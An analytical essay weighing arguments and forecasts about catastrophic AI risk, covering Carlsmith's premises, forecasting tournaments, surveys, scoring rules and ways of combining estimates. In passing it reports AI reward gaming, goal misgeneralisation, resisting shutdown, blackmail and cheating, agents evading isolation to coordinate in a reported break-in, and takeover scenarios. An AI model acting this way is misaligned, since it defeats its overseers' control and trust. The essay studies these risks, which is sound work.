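Believers in an explosion can fairly reply to the objections about bottlenecks and physics that a limit can be real and still be very high. If bottlenecks allowed only a tenfold speed-up, a decade of AI research would still fit into a year. Thorstad's demand for extraordinary evidence is reasonable when the claim is that machines will surpass people by as much as people surpass mice. It has less force against the claim that machines will become somewhat better than people at AI research, which might be enough to cause serious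 trouble.

Growth can also stop well short of any physical limit. Thorstad recalls a famous 1960 paper that fitted a curve to the growth of the world's population and predicted that the population would become infinite on Friday 13 November 2026, the date in its title. That day passed with a little over eight billion people alive, mainly because families had chosen to have fewer children. *Artificial Intelligence* (Bales, D'Alessandro and Kirk-Giannini 2024), a review of the arguments for catastrophe, describes a suggestion by the legal scholar Peter Salib that an AI might also choose to stop, refusing to improve itself because it could not control the goals of its successor.

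### Is intelligence one quantity?

Talk of doubling assumes that intelligence is a quantity that a machine can have more or less of. Pinker, a psychologist, and Scott Alexander, a psychiatrist and blogger, argued about this assumption in the autumn of 2026. On 20 September, Alexander challenged Pinker to a public debate on the danger of AI, and Pinker declined six days later. In *An Open Letter to Scott Alexander*, Pinker (2026) called such debates a spectator sport and most of the doom scenarios "preposterous".

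Pinker argues, in a passage Alexander quotes in his reply, that the scenarios treat intelligence as a quantity of power that increases from animals through dull and clever humans to an all-knowing machine. He thinks any intelligent system is a mechanism that solves some problems well and others badly, and that its knowledge of the world is limited to what somebody can learn through observation and experiment.

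Alexander answered that GPT-6 is more intelligent than GPT-3 in any ordinary sense of the word, and that GPT-9 will be more intelligent still. He pointed to research by Ruan, Maddison and Hashimoto in which a single factor explained about 80% of the variation in AI models' scores on tests as different as grammar and software engineering. He wrote that words like "big" are vague in close cases, such as a short, fat person beside a tall, thin one, but nobody doubts that a cruise ship is bigger than a person. He also reminded Pinker of his remarks in 2023, when Pinker noted that AI could not work out that someone alive in the morning and the evening was alive in the afternoon, and doubted that it would improve exponentially. According to IT之家's *哈佛大学心理学家：渲染"AI 末日"无助于应对风险，应审慎开展安全工程*, Pinker has since admitted that he underestimated how capable language models would become.

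Alexander has the better argument on whether models can be more or less intelligent overall. The 80% figure shows that a model good at one kind of test is usually good at others. But it doesn't provide a unit of intelligence, and without one nobody can say what "twice as intelligent" means. Notes from the Circus' *Intelligence Is Not a Quantity* makes this objection to forecasters who rank models as preschoolers and high-school students and then extrapolate from the ranking. A child moving from one school to the next may go through a series of different changes rather than equal steps along a single scale.

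The loop requires machines that are good at AI research, even if they are bad at other things, so it doesn't depend on intelligence being a single quantity. Bales and colleagues similarly argue that the danger depends on whether a system is highly capable at the tasks that help it gain power.

Pinker's remark about experiments is harder to answer. A machine that thinks a thousand times faster than a biologist must still wait for cells to grow. A machine doing AI research must likewise wait for large training runs to finish, which is one of the bottlenecks Thorstad has in mind. A clever researcher may need fewer experiments, but nobody knows how many fewer.

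### Would people lose control?

Very capable machines would not be dangerous if they reliably did what people wanted. Bales and colleagues describe two ways training can go wrong without anyone intending harm. First, the trainers may reward the wrong thing. Developers rewarded one system for scoring points in a boat-racing game, and it steered in circles collecting points instead of winning the race. Second, the system may learn a goal that produces the right behavior in training but not elsewhere. Another system learned to collect shields in a game with monsters, and kept collecting them after the monsters were gone.

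The worry about more capable AI systems comes from instrumental convergence, the idea that some things are useful for almost any goal. Money, computers and its own survival would all help a machine designed to prove theorems, so it may try to acquire the first two and resist being switched off. Critics reply that the goals engineers will actually give machines matter, not the range of all possible goals. Engineers also have a commercial reason to avoid disasters, but that is not much help if a system behaves well during testing and badly afterwards.

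Even Hubinger thinks the risk from existing models is low. That is more reassuring if the models reliably do what people want than if they are just not yet able to do great harm. Safety that depends on inability will end if the models are improving quickly, and METR's time horizons suggest that they are. However, those time horizons are based on software tasks, and being able to complete long ones doesn't mean a model could take over the world.

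The July break-in at Hugging Face is also relevant to this step. According to Singal, OpenAI had meant to isolate its agents from one another, but they found ways to communicate and coordinate. Singal also says OpenAI noticed nothing until Hugging Face told it. That is a serious failure of supervision, but it is much weaker evidence that people could not have stopped the agents once they knew what was happening.

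### Would the loss of control be catastrophic?

An uncontrolled machine can do great harm only if it also has the power to do so. *The mistake of conflating intelligence and power*, an essay on the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel's website, casts doubt on the idea that intelligence alone provides that power. It argues that physicists don't run the world, while presidents are powerful because millions of people accept their authority, and a machine that is brilliant at coding has no such following. The essay predicts that firms run by AI will outcompete other firms in the ordinary way, rather than that a single AI will outwit everyone.

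This is a good objection to stories about a lone genius in a computer, but machines could gain power in other ways. Bales and colleagues point out that software is easy to copy, so a capable AI could soon become a very large population, and that people may hand over power themselves, as an army might if it let AI control its drones. Neither possibility needs an intelligence explosion. Someone convinced by Thorstad can therefore rule out one route to catastrophe and still worry about others, and Thorstad himself says only that his argument allays fears that depend on the explosion.

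Measuring the length of tasks a model can finish reveals little about this last step. Nobody can safely test it directly, so the evidence has to come from smaller failures and from reasoning about how power works.

### Can anyone prove Yudkowsky and Soares wrong?

Yudkowsky and Soares are much more certain about the last two steps than most people who worry about those steps. Developers train AI by gradient descent, which repeatedly adjusts the numbers inside a model so that its outputs score better. Yudkowsky and Soares argue that this rewards behaviour without determining the motives behind it. They compare it with evolution, which selected people for having descendants and produced, among other things, a love of ice cream. They expect a mature AI to have strange preferences that its makers neither chose nor foresaw, and to kill everyone as a side effect of pursuing them. They also argue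 that engineers could not learn from the mistake, because engineers can test their methods only on systems too weak to kill everyone, and the methods must then work the first time on a system strong enough to do so.

Barnett, Erdil and Besiroglu (2025) reply in *Unfalsifiable stories of doom* that this theory makes no testable predictions about the systems that exist before the predicted catastrophe. They have an interest in the answer because they run Mechanize, a company whose critics say its work will destroy the world, but their argument can be judged without trusting them. They point out that millions of people use AI every day and rarely, if ever, catch it plotting murder. Yudkowsky and Soares answer that a friendly chatbot proves little, because its makers trained it to sound friendly. Barnett and colleagues compare this to suspecting that a colleague who brings homemade cookies to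 the office is plotting to poison everyone, which is possible but not worth believing without specific evidence.

They also dispute the comparison with evolution. Natural selection can act only on genes, which don't record what an animal learns during its life, whereas gradient descent adjusts every part of the network that produces the behaviour. They think training an AI is more like raising a child, whose values usually resemble those of the people who raised it. They also expect AI to pass through many stages between helpless and all-powerful, which would give engineers time to find and fix problems, as they did with cars and planes.

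A reader, S.K., replied to the essay on the forum LessWrong. S.K. notes that no existing AI could survive without people or take over from them, so even an AI that wanted to take over would gain nothing by trying now. Both sides should therefore expect to have seen no attempt so far. The essay also claims that AI misbehaviour has so far been recognisably human (blackmail, cheating, flattery). S.K. replies that some of it is not, such as one chatbot's obsession with spirals, and that human motives would not be very comforting anyway, since humans have committed genocide.

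S.K.'s reply about takeovers is sound, but it also means that harmless behaviour is not evidence for either theory if both predict it. The disagreement then has to be settled in some other way. Whether a theory can be falsified also depends on its rival. An astronomer who says that an asteroid will hit the Earth and one who says that it will narrowly miss may predict the same lights in the sky for months. That doesn't make either astronomer a theologian, which is what Barnett and colleagues compare Yudkowsky and Soares to. Barnett and colleagues' own belief that step-by-step repairs will keep working is equally hard to test on machines that nobody has built.

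Their complaint about how Yudkowsky and Soares treat evidence is stronger. Yudkowsky and Soares list six kinds of AI misbehaviour in support of their theory. If such incidents make the theory more likely, tests in which AIs behave well must make it less likely, at least slightly. Suppose a certain kind of cheating has a 60% chance of appearing in a test if the theory is true and a 40% chance if it is false. Finding it multiplies the odds in favour of the theory by 1.5, and not finding it divides them by 1.5.

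Both sides could commit to predictions about whether, over the next few years, faults that engineers have fixed in one model will return in the next, more capable one, and whether models will behave worse when they believe that nobody is watching. Repeated good results should make Yudkowsky and Soares less confident in their position, and repeated bad results should do the same for Barnett and colleagues, though neither would prove what a superintelligence would do.

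### Carlsmith's calculation

The philosopher Joe Carlsmith made the best-known attempt to put numbers on a chain of this kind, in *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?* (2022). He estimated the probability that, by 2070, AI would cause an existential catastrophe by seeking power nobody meant it to have. His six premises don't mention an intelligence explosion. Each percentage assumes that all the earlier premises are true. The last column shows what the final answer would be if the premise in that row were certain and the other percentages stayed the same.

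| Premise | Carlsmith's figure | Answer if certain |
|---|---:|---:|
| People can affordably build highly capable AI that makes plans and understands its situation | 65% | 7.9% |
| They have strong incentives to build and use it | 80% | 6.4% |
| It is much harder to build such AI so that it doesn't seek unintended power than to build AI that does but still looks attractive to use | 40% | 12.8% |
| Some of the AI in use seeks power in ways that do over $1 trillion of damage | 65% | 7.9% |
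| This grows until nearly all of humanity has permanently lost power | 40% | 12.8% |
| That loss is an existential catastrophe | 95% | 5.4% |

0.65 × 0.80 × 0.40 × 0.65 × 0.40 × 0.95 ≈ 0.05

The answer was about 5%. Carlsmith later raised his overall estimate to more than 10%, the figure that Bales and colleagues cite.

Recent progress in AI bears mainly on the first two premises. If both were certain, the answer would rise to about 10%, even without new evidence that AI would seek power. The largest changes come from the two premises at 40%, which concern the difficulty of building safe systems and the chance of stopping unsafe ones. Changing the difficulty premise to 10% would lower the answer to 1.3%, and changing it to 80% would raise the answer above 10%. Small disagreements about several premises can also produce a large disagreement about the answer. Lowering each of the first five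 figures by ten percentage points gives 1.8%, and raising each by ten gives 12%.

Readers who find each step of a long scenario plausible may accept the whole without noticing that one step has little support, or that an assumption is missing from the list. Leaving an assumption out when multiplying the steps' probabilities has the same effect as giving it a probability of 100%. Readers can also overlook an assumption that is part of a definition. Carlsmith's first premise concerns AI that makes plans in pursuit of goals, but the researcher Eric Drexler has argued that people could build very advanced AI without goals of that kind. A reader who thinks only about whether AI will be "highly capable" may give that premise too high a probability.

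Splitting a claim into many steps can also make the estimated probability too low. Yudkowsky calls this the multiple-stage fallacy. People don't like to say 99%, so they say 90%, and six steps at 90% come to 53%. They may also forget that each figure should assume the earlier steps have happened, and they leave out other routes to the same result. In August 2015, the forecaster Nate Silver listed six stages that Donald Trump would have to survive to become the Republican candidate for president. A 50% chance at each stage gave about 2%, and Trump won the nomination. Silver should have set the later chances higher, because a candidate who has survived three stages is plainly stronger than he looked at the start. The win alone doesn't show that the estimate was too low, since events with a 2% chance sometimes happen.

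One way to catch either mistake is to calculate the chance of a good ending by the same method. Suppose safety requires companies to recognise the danger, find a solution in time and use it everywhere, and someone gives each step an 80% chance, assuming the earlier steps succeed. Multiplying these gives a 51% chance of safety. If the same person accepts Carlsmith's 5% for catastrophe, 44% is unaccounted for. Some of it may belong to futures in which the danger never arises or people stop it in another way, and the rest means that at least one of the two estimates is wrong.

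## Estimating the probability of something that has never happened

Carlsmith reached his 5% by multiplying six percentages, each of them a judgement. The two other ways to estimate a probability are to count past cases and to calculate from a model of how the event would happen. In *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy*, the computer scientists Narayanan and Kapoor (2024) examined all three methods and concluded that none gives a government good reason to rely on any figure for human extinction from AI.

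### Counting cases and building models

An insurer estimates a driver's chance of crashing from how often similar drivers crash. Those drivers are the reference class, and the insurer has to choose whether it includes everyone in the same city, or only people of the same age with the same kind of car. Narayanan and Kapoor suggest that this choice might change the estimate by only about a fifth, but it matters more for political events. They quote Philip Tetlock, who studies forecasting, on whether Greece would leave the euro. No country had ever done so, but a forecaster could treat a Greek exit as a failed negotiation, a withdrawal from an international agreement or a forced change of currency, and each class might give a different frequency.

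Nobody has recorded an asteroid strike big enough to threaten civilisation, but scientists can still estimate the chance of one. They have observed thousands of small impacts and found that impacts become rarer with size in a regular pattern, which they can extend to sizes nobody has observed. They then use physics and data from nuclear weapons tests to work out how large an impact would have to be to darken the sky with dust and ruin farming worldwide.

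Some invented round numbers show how the extension works. Suppose that one impact of a certain energy happens every year, and that each tenfold increase in energy makes impacts five times rarer. An impact a hundred million times as energetic is eight such steps away:

5⁸ ≈ 390,000 years between impacts, or about 1 chance in 3,900 per century

If each step made impacts six times rarer instead, the answer would be about 1 in 17,000. So even a good physical model leaves some doubt, which scientists can reduce by counting more impacts.

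For the singularity, it isn't clear what to count. Narayanan and Kapoor list some classes that people have tried, including the extinction of animal species, the industrial revolution and accidents that killed large numbers of people. They argue that none of these can show whether anyone will build a superintelligence or lose control of it. Past scares about technology are another possible class, but they have problems too. No new technology has killed everyone, but many meetings between peoples with very unequal weapons, such as the Spanish and the Aztecs, ended terribly for the weaker side. To choose which of these to count, a forecaster must first decide whether a superintelligence would be more like a tool or an invader, which is much of what the two sides disagree about.

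Engineers can sometimes estimate the probability of a disaster that has never happened by splitting it into smaller failures that they can count. *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling* (Jackson, Raman and colleagues, 2026) traces this method to the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission's 1975 Reactor Safety Study. Suppose a reactor's main pump fails once in 100 years, and the backup pump fails 1 in every 100 times the operators need it. If the two failures are independent, the reactor will lose its cooling about once in 10,000 years.

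The method works when engineers can list in advance the ways a system might fail. Jackson and colleagues explain that nobody can yet do this for the most advanced AI systems, which have general abilities and work in open-ended settings. Carlsmith's calculation has the same form as the reactor study, but its percentages aren't based on records like those the study had for pumps. Researchers can still collect data on some of the steps. For example, they can measure how fast AI models improve or how often faults return after engineers fix them, but no such records exist for the steps about losing control of a superintelligence.

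### A number without a record

The only remaining basis for an estimate is judgement. The resulting figure is called "P(doom)", short for "probability of doom". Harford (2026), in *The problem with P(doom)*, describes it as a made-up number that spares people the trouble of keeping all the considerations in their heads. Narayanan and Kapoor object that if two people announced an 80% chance that aliens would land within ten years, listeners would ask for the evidence and would not be impressed by the percentage. The same applies to a forecaster who gives a probability of human extinction from AI without a count or a model.

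They object to governments basing policy on such forecasts, but not to their use in academic work, and they accept that companies may find them useful. They argue that a state that limits people's freedom owes those people reasons, and that "a forecaster said 10%" isn't one. They reposted the essay in the autumn of 2026 as *AI existential risk probabilities are (still) too unreliable to inform policy*. In a new preface, they wrote that they don't accuse forecasters of trying to mislead anyone and that putting numbers on forecasts is generally good. Narayanan himself advises a forecasting panel on AI. They want policymakers to realise that these particular numbers do not come from a tested method.

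A forecaster who can't explain an estimate might still deserve trust because of a good record. People follow racing tipsters for that reason. Comparing records requires a way to score forecasts.

### How to score a forecast

Two scores are common. The Brier score is the square of the gap between the forecast and the outcome, where the outcome counts as 1 if the event happened and 0 if it did not:

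Brier score = (forecast − outcome)²

A perfect score is 0, and higher scores are worse. The logarithmic score is the natural logarithm of the probability that the forecaster gave to what happened. A perfect score is again 0, but more negative scores are worse. Under both rules, forecasters who want the best average score should state the probability they believe.

The table compares a forecaster who gives an event a 1% chance with one who gives it a chance of one in a million.

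| Forecast | Brier, event doesn't happen | Brier, event happens | Logarithmic, event doesn't happen | Logarithmic, event happens |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| 1% | 0.0001 | 0.98 | −0.01 | −4.6 |
| 1 in a million | 0.000000000001 | 1.00 | −0.000001 | −13.8 |

As long as the event doesn't happen, the two scores are almost the same, even though one forecast is ten thousand times the other. Narayanan and Kapoor imagine two forecasters who answer different sets of questions, with the true probabilities spread evenly between 0 and 100%. Both forecasters know the true probabilities. One always states them, while the other says 1% whenever the true probability is lower. For a 95% chance that the better forecaster had the better average score, each would have to make about a hundred million forecasts under the logarithmic score and about a trillion under the Brier score.

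The numbers are so large because the two forecasters differ on only one question in a hundred, and even there the exaggeration worsens the score very little. The average gap is about 1 in 10,000 under the logarithmic score and 1 in a million under the Brier score, and luck changes the scores far more than that. The number of forecasts needed to distinguish a gap from luck grows with the inverse square of the gap, which is a hundred million for the logarithmic score and a trillion for the Brier score.

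However, the result depends heavily on the set-up. If both forecasters answered the same questions, most of the luck would cancel out, and roughly a hundred thousand questions would be enough under either score. An examiner who asked only about very unlikely events would need far fewer. Suppose a forecaster gives a 1% chance to each of 300 unrelated events whose true probability is one in a million. Almost certainly, none of them will happen. If 1% were right, the chance of seeing none would be only 0.99³⁰⁰, or about 5%. So Narayanan and Kapoor overstate the problem when they call this kind of exaggeration undetectable. In practice, though, nobody can find 300 unrelated events that resemble extinction by AI, and a person who is good at judging rare floods may be bad at judging AI.

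They also argue that the logarithmic score encourages high estimates. Anyone who gives a probability of zero to something that then happens receives an infinitely bad score, so an unsure forecaster has reason to stay near the top of the plausible range. But a forecaster does best by reporting the average of the range. Someone who thinks the chance is equally likely to be 1% or one in a million should say about 0.5%. That is an honest probability for a single event, even though it is half the higher figure and about 5,000 times the lower one.

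### The tournament of 2022

The most elaborate attempt to get better judgements was the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, which the Forecasting Research Institute ran in 2022. The participants, 169 according to Longterm Wiki, included AI experts and "superforecasters", people with the best records at predicting events such as elections and wars. For months they exchanged information and tried to persuade one another. According to the institute's *Announcing “Forecasting Existential Risks”*, the organisers paid bonuses for persuasive reasoning and for accurately predicting other participants' predictions, because nobody could wait until 2100 to score the answers. They also asked about 2024 and 2030, to check later whether people who are right about the near future are also right about the distant one.

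The AI experts' median estimate of the chance that AI would cause human extinction by 2100 was 3%, and the middle half of them gave figures between 0.25% and 12%. The superforecasters' median was 0.38%. A quarter of them gave 1% or more, and another quarter gave figures too close to zero to read on the organisers' graph.

Few participants changed their minds, even though they were offered money for persuading others. The Forecasting Research Institute then brought together 22 people who disagreed strongly about AI. *Results from an adversarial collaboration on AI risk* reports that the worried group put the chance of an existential catastrophe by 2100 at 20%, and the sceptical group put it at 0.12%. Many of their disagreements came from general views of how the world works rather than anything particular to AI.

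Months of argument should have brought the estimates closer together if either side had decisive evidence. Nielsen (2023), in *Notes on Existential Risk from Artificial Superintelligence*, compares the debate with physics, where the evidence that moving clocks run slow quickly convinced nearly everyone, even though the idea seems absurd. Nielsen thinks the arguments for and against an AI catastrophe are both too weak to do this, so people tend to keep the opinion of their friends. The stalemate doesn't show that the risk is small or that the truth lies in the middle.

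Narayanan and Kapoor read the participants' explanations and found ordinary speculation, such as that an AI might cool the planet because computers run faster in the cold, or might look for resources in space and leave people alone. They also doubt that paying people to predict one another's estimates will work when there is little evidence to find. Forecasters in a later tournament could start from the published medians, and the estimates would converge without becoming more accurate.

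### The newest estimates

AI Impacts, a research group, has surveyed AI researchers four times since 2016. It ran the latest survey in December 2024 and published it in September 2026. Portfolio, a Hungarian news site, gives the details in *Nem csak a techcégek lázadói félnek* (2026). AI Impacts sent 19,874 invitations and received 2,052 replies, about one in ten. The median estimate of the chance that AI would cause human extinction or a similarly permanent and severe loss of human power was 10%, and the mean was 18.3%. In the 2023 survey, the median was 5% and the mean was 16.2%, according to *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026).

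The doubling of the median makes the change in opinion look larger than it was. The mean rose by only about two percentage points. People usually answer such questions in round numbers, so the median can jump when only a few of them change their answers. When AI Impacts pooled three versions of the question, 51% of the researchers gave a chance of at least 10%. If two in every hundred had said 5% instead, the median would have been below 10%.

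The wording of a question also affects the answers. In the 2023 survey, Grace, Sandkühler and Stewart found that between 38% and 51% of researchers gave at least a 10% chance to outcomes as bad as extinction, depending on how they were asked. In the newest survey, researchers expected an even chance by 2042 that machines would do every task better and more cheaply than people, but didn't expect the same chance of every occupation being automated until 2098. The reason for the 56-year gap is unclear, and Portfolio reports that AI Impacts isn't sure of it either.

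Nine in ten of the invited researchers did not reply, and worried researchers may have been more likely to answer. Katja Grace, who leads the survey, argues in AI Impacts' *FAQ* that misunderstandings have made the survey's methods look weaker than they are. The choice of respondents can greatly affect the result. In an extreme case, the audience at a public event on AI risk at Harvard gave a mean answer of 50.5% to a similar question before the event began, according to *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event*.

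The Forecasting Research Institute regularly surveys a panel of experts, superforecasters and members of the public. Its *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* describes a round in May and June 2026 that asked how likely AI is to directly cause a catastrophe that kills more than 10% of the world's people. The experts put the chance at 0.3% by 2030, 2% by 2050 and 5% by 2100. The institute's *Automating Catastrophic Risk Forecasts* (2026) compares these figures with four leading AI models' answers to a similar question on 10 September. The models' median was 0.47% by 2030, 6% by 2050 and 12.3% by 2100.

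| Who answered, and when | Outcome | By | Median |
|---|---|---|---:|
| Superforecasters, 2022 | Human extinction from AI | 2100 | 0.38% |
| AI experts, 2022 | Human extinction from AI | 2100 | 3% |
| AI researchers, December 2024 | Extinction, or permanent and severe loss of human power | No date | 10% |
| Panel of experts, May–June 2026 | AI kills over 10% of people | 2100 | 5% |
| Four AI models, September 2026 | AI kills at least 10% of people | 2100 | 12.3% |

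These figures are probabilities of different outcomes, so the table does not show the risk rising or falling. Extinction would count as a disaster that kills at least 10% of people, but most such disasters would leave billions alive. A machine government that took power without killing anyone would count only in the December 2024 survey. Some studies outside the table count much smaller losses as catastrophes. IDM's *AI Risks Could Turn Catastrophic by 2030, Experts Warn* reports that a panel of 272 experts judged 18 of 24 kinds of AI risk more than 10% likely to cause a catastrophe by 2030. But a loss of $100 billion was enough to count as a catastrophe, and a single severe hurricane can cost that much.

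The AI models' answers deserve some attention because models are now very good at forecasting. In July 2026 one matched superforecasters on the institute's test, and in September an AI won a seasonal contest on the forecasting site Metaculus for the first time. But success on questions settled within months is weak evidence of skill at predicting 2050. The same is true of superforecasters. Hindustan Times' *Artificial intelligence now beats some of the best human forecasters* describes research from 2015 in which superforecasters predicted events 300 days ahead as reliably as ordinary forecasters predicted events 60 days ahead. That is impressive, but 300 days is much shorter than the time left until 2050. The models have also learned from what people have written about AI risk, so their estimates are not independent of the human ones.

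Another of Nielsen's objections to P(doom) is that the outcome depends on what people choose to do. If astronomers found a large asteroid heading for the Earth and everyone was sure that engineers would deflect it, the probability of disaster would be close to zero, but only because the engineers were going to act. It would be absurd to cancel the mission because the probability was so low. A low estimate for AI may likewise include the assumption that governments will take the danger seriously. A government therefore needs at least two estimates, one for if it acts and one for if it doesn't. *The AI Forecasting Agenda* (Alexander, 2026) reports that the institute tested AI models about a year earlier and found that they did significantly worse on "if" questions like these than on ordinary ones.

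### Why use rough numbers at all?

Forecasters who defend rough probabilities reply that the alternative is usually a vague word, which has the same drawback as "moderate" in the Politico poll. Lina Khan, then head of the US Federal Trade Commission, called herself an optimist about technology because her P(doom) was only 15%. Narayanan and Kapoor, who cite her remark, call that about a thousand times too high for an optimist. The example shows that people can misread a number, but without the number nobody would have noticed how far apart Khan and her critics were.

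Numbers also commit people to changing their minds. Suppose that a sceptic puts the chance of an AI catastrophe at one in a million, and a worried person puts it at 10%. They then consider whether AI will help someone to shut down the American power grid for a day. The sceptic gives this a 1% chance and the worried person gives it 80%. If it happens, neither can consistently raise their estimate of catastrophe beyond the old estimate divided by the chance they gave to the attack:

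sceptic: 0.000001 ÷ 0.01 = 0.0001, or 1 in 10,000

worried person: 0.10 ÷ 0.80 = 0.125, or 12.5%

The sceptic's estimate could rise as much as a hundredfold, the worried person's by only a quarter. If the grid stays up, that counts more against the worried person's view. This works even if neither knows the true probability of catastrophe, but both have to write down their numbers before the event.

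Rough probabilities have proved useful for political events that seemed just as hard to judge. Forecasters on Metaculus collectively put the chance that Russia would invade Ukraine at 34% in mid-December 2021 and at 70% on 11 February 2022, while some commentators were still writing that it would not happen. Russia invaded on 24 February. This is a good argument for estimating the probability of wars, but a weaker one for estimating the probability of extinction, because forecasters can learn from earlier wars.

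Other critics point out that if nobody can estimate the risk, nobody can be confident that it is low. Yet Narayanan and Kapoor say that restricting AI development is unnecessary and would probably increase the risk, which is also a claim about probabilities. They answer part of this objection in advance by placing the burden of proof on whoever wants to restrict people's freedom. For that reason, they discuss at length why forecasters might exaggerate the risk (for example, people who think AI is tremendously powerful are more likely to study it) and leave aside why forecasters might underestimate it. This principle is reasonable for deciding who should have to justify a law, but it does not help estimate how large the danger is. People who never agreed to be exposed to that danger could also claim that companies owe them a justification.

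Refusing to estimate a probability often means acting as if it were zero. Suppose a government could certainly prevent a trillion-dollar disaster by spending $1 billion. If it declines only because the probability is unknown, it is acting as if the chance of disaster were below 1 in 1,000. Officials who compare the costs and benefits of a law may likewise leave out harms that no one has quantified. But this argument doesn't apply to everyone who distrusts the estimates. Narayanan and Kapoor recommend policies that would be worthwhile across a range of risks, and someone can choose those without treating the danger as zero.

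Their critique is strongest against people who quote a single figure as if somebody had measured it. It does not show that an estimate of 10% is too high, or that every estimate is equally good.

### Forecasters who expected too little

Narayanan and Kapoor wrote that anyone who relies on these forecasts should trust superforecasters over AI experts, because training in forecasting usually matters more than knowledge of the subject. Recent forecasts of AI progress give some reason to doubt that. In *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, Todd (2026) scored 18 months of predictions and found that superforecasters and the general public had underestimated AI progress most. AI experts underestimated it less, and the heads of AI companies slightly overestimated it.

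Recent forecasts greatly underestimated AI progress. Superforecasters expected OpenAI and Anthropic to reach a combined annual revenue of $90 billion by the end of 2026, but they passed $100 billion by July. Todd, who was more optimistic than most, predicted that AI would score 32% on FrontierMath, a test of difficult mathematics, by the end of 2026. It scored 94% by September. In the AI Impacts survey, the median researcher expected AI to solve a famous open problem, such as one of the Millennium Prize problems, in about 2054. Todd writes that AI seems to have solved one in September 2026. According to Alexander, as late as that summer, top human and AI forecasters gave this only a 5% chance of happening in 2026.

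These misses provide less independent evidence than their number suggests, because one wrong guess about the trend in AI progress could spoil dozens of forecasts. Todd explains that progress had sped up in 2024 and that forecasters did not know whether the faster trend would last. Superforecasters have also adjusted their forecasts. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* reports that in the spring of 2026, their median date for AI to complete eight-hour software tasks with 80% reliability was 2028, while the experts' was 2030.

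How much the superforecasters' mistakes should change anyone's view of the risk depends on how they reached their estimates. Suppose one superforecaster reached 0.38% by multiplying a 10% chance that anyone builds superintelligence this century by a 3.8% chance that it then kills everyone. If superintelligence now looks certain, that estimate should rise tenfold, to 3.8%. If another superforecaster reached 0.38% by multiplying a 95% chance of superintelligence by a 0.4% chance of extinction, the same news would raise the estimate only to 0.4%.

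Forecasters who underestimated how fast AI would improve could still be right about whether people can control it. Faster progress could make control harder by leaving less time to prepare, but that claim needs its own evidence. Most of the forecasters expected AI to have no large effect on economic growth or employment by now, and Todd finds that they were right, even though AI has done far better on tests than they predicted. Still, a superforecaster's reputation is now a weaker reason to accept a very low estimate than it was in 2022.

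### Combining estimates that disagree

Someone who can't tell which of several forecasters is right may want to combine their estimates, and the method can matter more than the estimates. Suppose three people put the chance of a catastrophe at 0.01%, 1% and 20%. The ordinary average adds the figures and divides by three, while the geometric mean multiplies them and takes the cube root.

ordinary average: (0.01 + 1 + 20) ÷ 3 ≈ 7%

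geometric mean: ∛(0.01 × 1 × 20) ≈ 0.6%

One answer is twelve times the other, though both use the same three opinions. The median, which most surveys report, is 1%.

The ordinary average makes sense if the three people have different theories and one of them is right. Suppose a doctor has narrowed a patient's illness down to three equally likely diseases, with death rates of 0.01%, 1% and 20%. The patient's chance of dying is 7%, not 0.6%. The average depends almost entirely on the highest figure. If the most sceptical person lowered their estimate from 0.01% to one in a million, the average would still be 7%.

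The geometric mean makes sense if all three people are estimating the same quantity from similar evidence and are as likely to be ten times too high as ten times too low. Errors of that kind cancel when the estimates are multiplied, but not when they are added. However, a single very low estimate can pull the geometric mean down sharply. If the sceptic moved to one in a million, it would drop to 0.13%, and if the sceptic said zero, it would be zero whatever the others said. A careful forecaster would use odds instead of probabilities, because the geometric means of the chances for and against an event don't add up to 100%. In this example, using odds also gives about 0.6%.

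Surveys involve similar choices. To get a single forecast from AI Impacts' data on dates, analysts must fit a curve to each person's answers and then decide how to combine the curves (Adamczewski, 2024, *How should we analyse survey forecasts of AI timelines?*). Both steps take judgement, so two analysts could draw different conclusions from the same answers.

For an AI catastrophe, the ordinary average is usually easier to defend. The institute's work with the 22 participants suggests that people disagree because they have different pictures of the world, much like the doctor's three diseases, and not because they randomly misread the same instrument. The three pictures need not have equal weight. Someone who thinks the 0.01% view has a 60% chance of being right, the 1% view 30% and the 20% view 10% should arrive at about 2.3%, nearly all of it from the 20% view, which they consider least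 likely to be right.

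## Allowing for mistakes in a reassuring calculation

Suppose a team of physicists calculates that an experiment has a one in a billion chance of destroying the Earth. A reader who finds nothing wrong with their report should still put the chance higher, because the report may contain a mistake nobody has noticed. As Ord, Hillerbrand and Sandberg explain in *Probing the Improbable* (2008), one in a billion is the probability of disaster only if the team's argument is sound.

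The disaster could happen in two ways. The argument may be sound and the experimenters are extraordinarily unlucky, or the argument may be flawed and the disaster happens for a reason the team missed. Adding the two gives the total probability. Write X for the catastrophe, A for "the argument is sound", and a vertical bar for "given that":

P(X) = P(X|A) × P(A) + P(X|not A) × P(not A)

The first product is the chance of catastrophe if the argument is sound, multiplied by the chance that it is sound. The second is the chance of catastrophe if the argument is flawed, multiplied by the chance that it is flawed. The team's report gives only P(X|A).

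Ord and colleagues suppose that the argument has only a 1 in 1,000 chance of a serious flaw, and that even if it is flawed, the chance of catastrophe is only 1 in 1,000.

P(X) = 0.000000001 × 0.999 + 0.001 × 0.001 ≈ 0.000001

The total is just over one in a million, about a thousand times the reported figure. Almost all of it comes from the second product, so if the Earth were destroyed, the most likely explanation would be a mistake in the report. If the report's argument were that the disaster is impossible, P(X|A) would be zero, but the total would still be one in a million.

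### Theory, model and calculation

To judge how likely an argument is to be flawed, Ord and colleagues divide it into a theory, a model and a calculation. An astronomer who wants to know whether an asteroid will hit the Earth might use Newton's laws as the theory. The model applies those laws to this asteroid, with its measured position and speed and whichever planets the astronomer decides to include. The calculation works out the asteroid's path. The argument is sound only if the theory and the model are accurate enough for the purpose and the calculation is correct:

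P(A) = P(theory) × P(model, given the theory) × P(calculation)

If these chances were 99.99%, 99.9% and 99%, the argument would have about a 1.1% chance of being flawed, mostly because of possible errors in the calculation. Having a second person check the sums would therefore reduce the risk much more than better physics would.

Scientists have made serious mistakes of each kind. Lord Kelvin estimated from the Earth's loss of heat that it was 20 to 40 million years old, about a hundred times too young. His theory was inadequate because nobody yet knew that radioactive decay produces heat inside the Earth. In 1954, the designers of the Castle Bravo hydrogen bomb expected an explosion of 4 to 8 megatons and got 15. They understood the relevant theory, but their model left out a reaction involving lithium-7 that supplied much of the energy. Fallout from the test killed a Japanese fisherman.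 In 1999, NASA lost a Mars spacecraft because one piece of software used imperial units and another expected metric ones.

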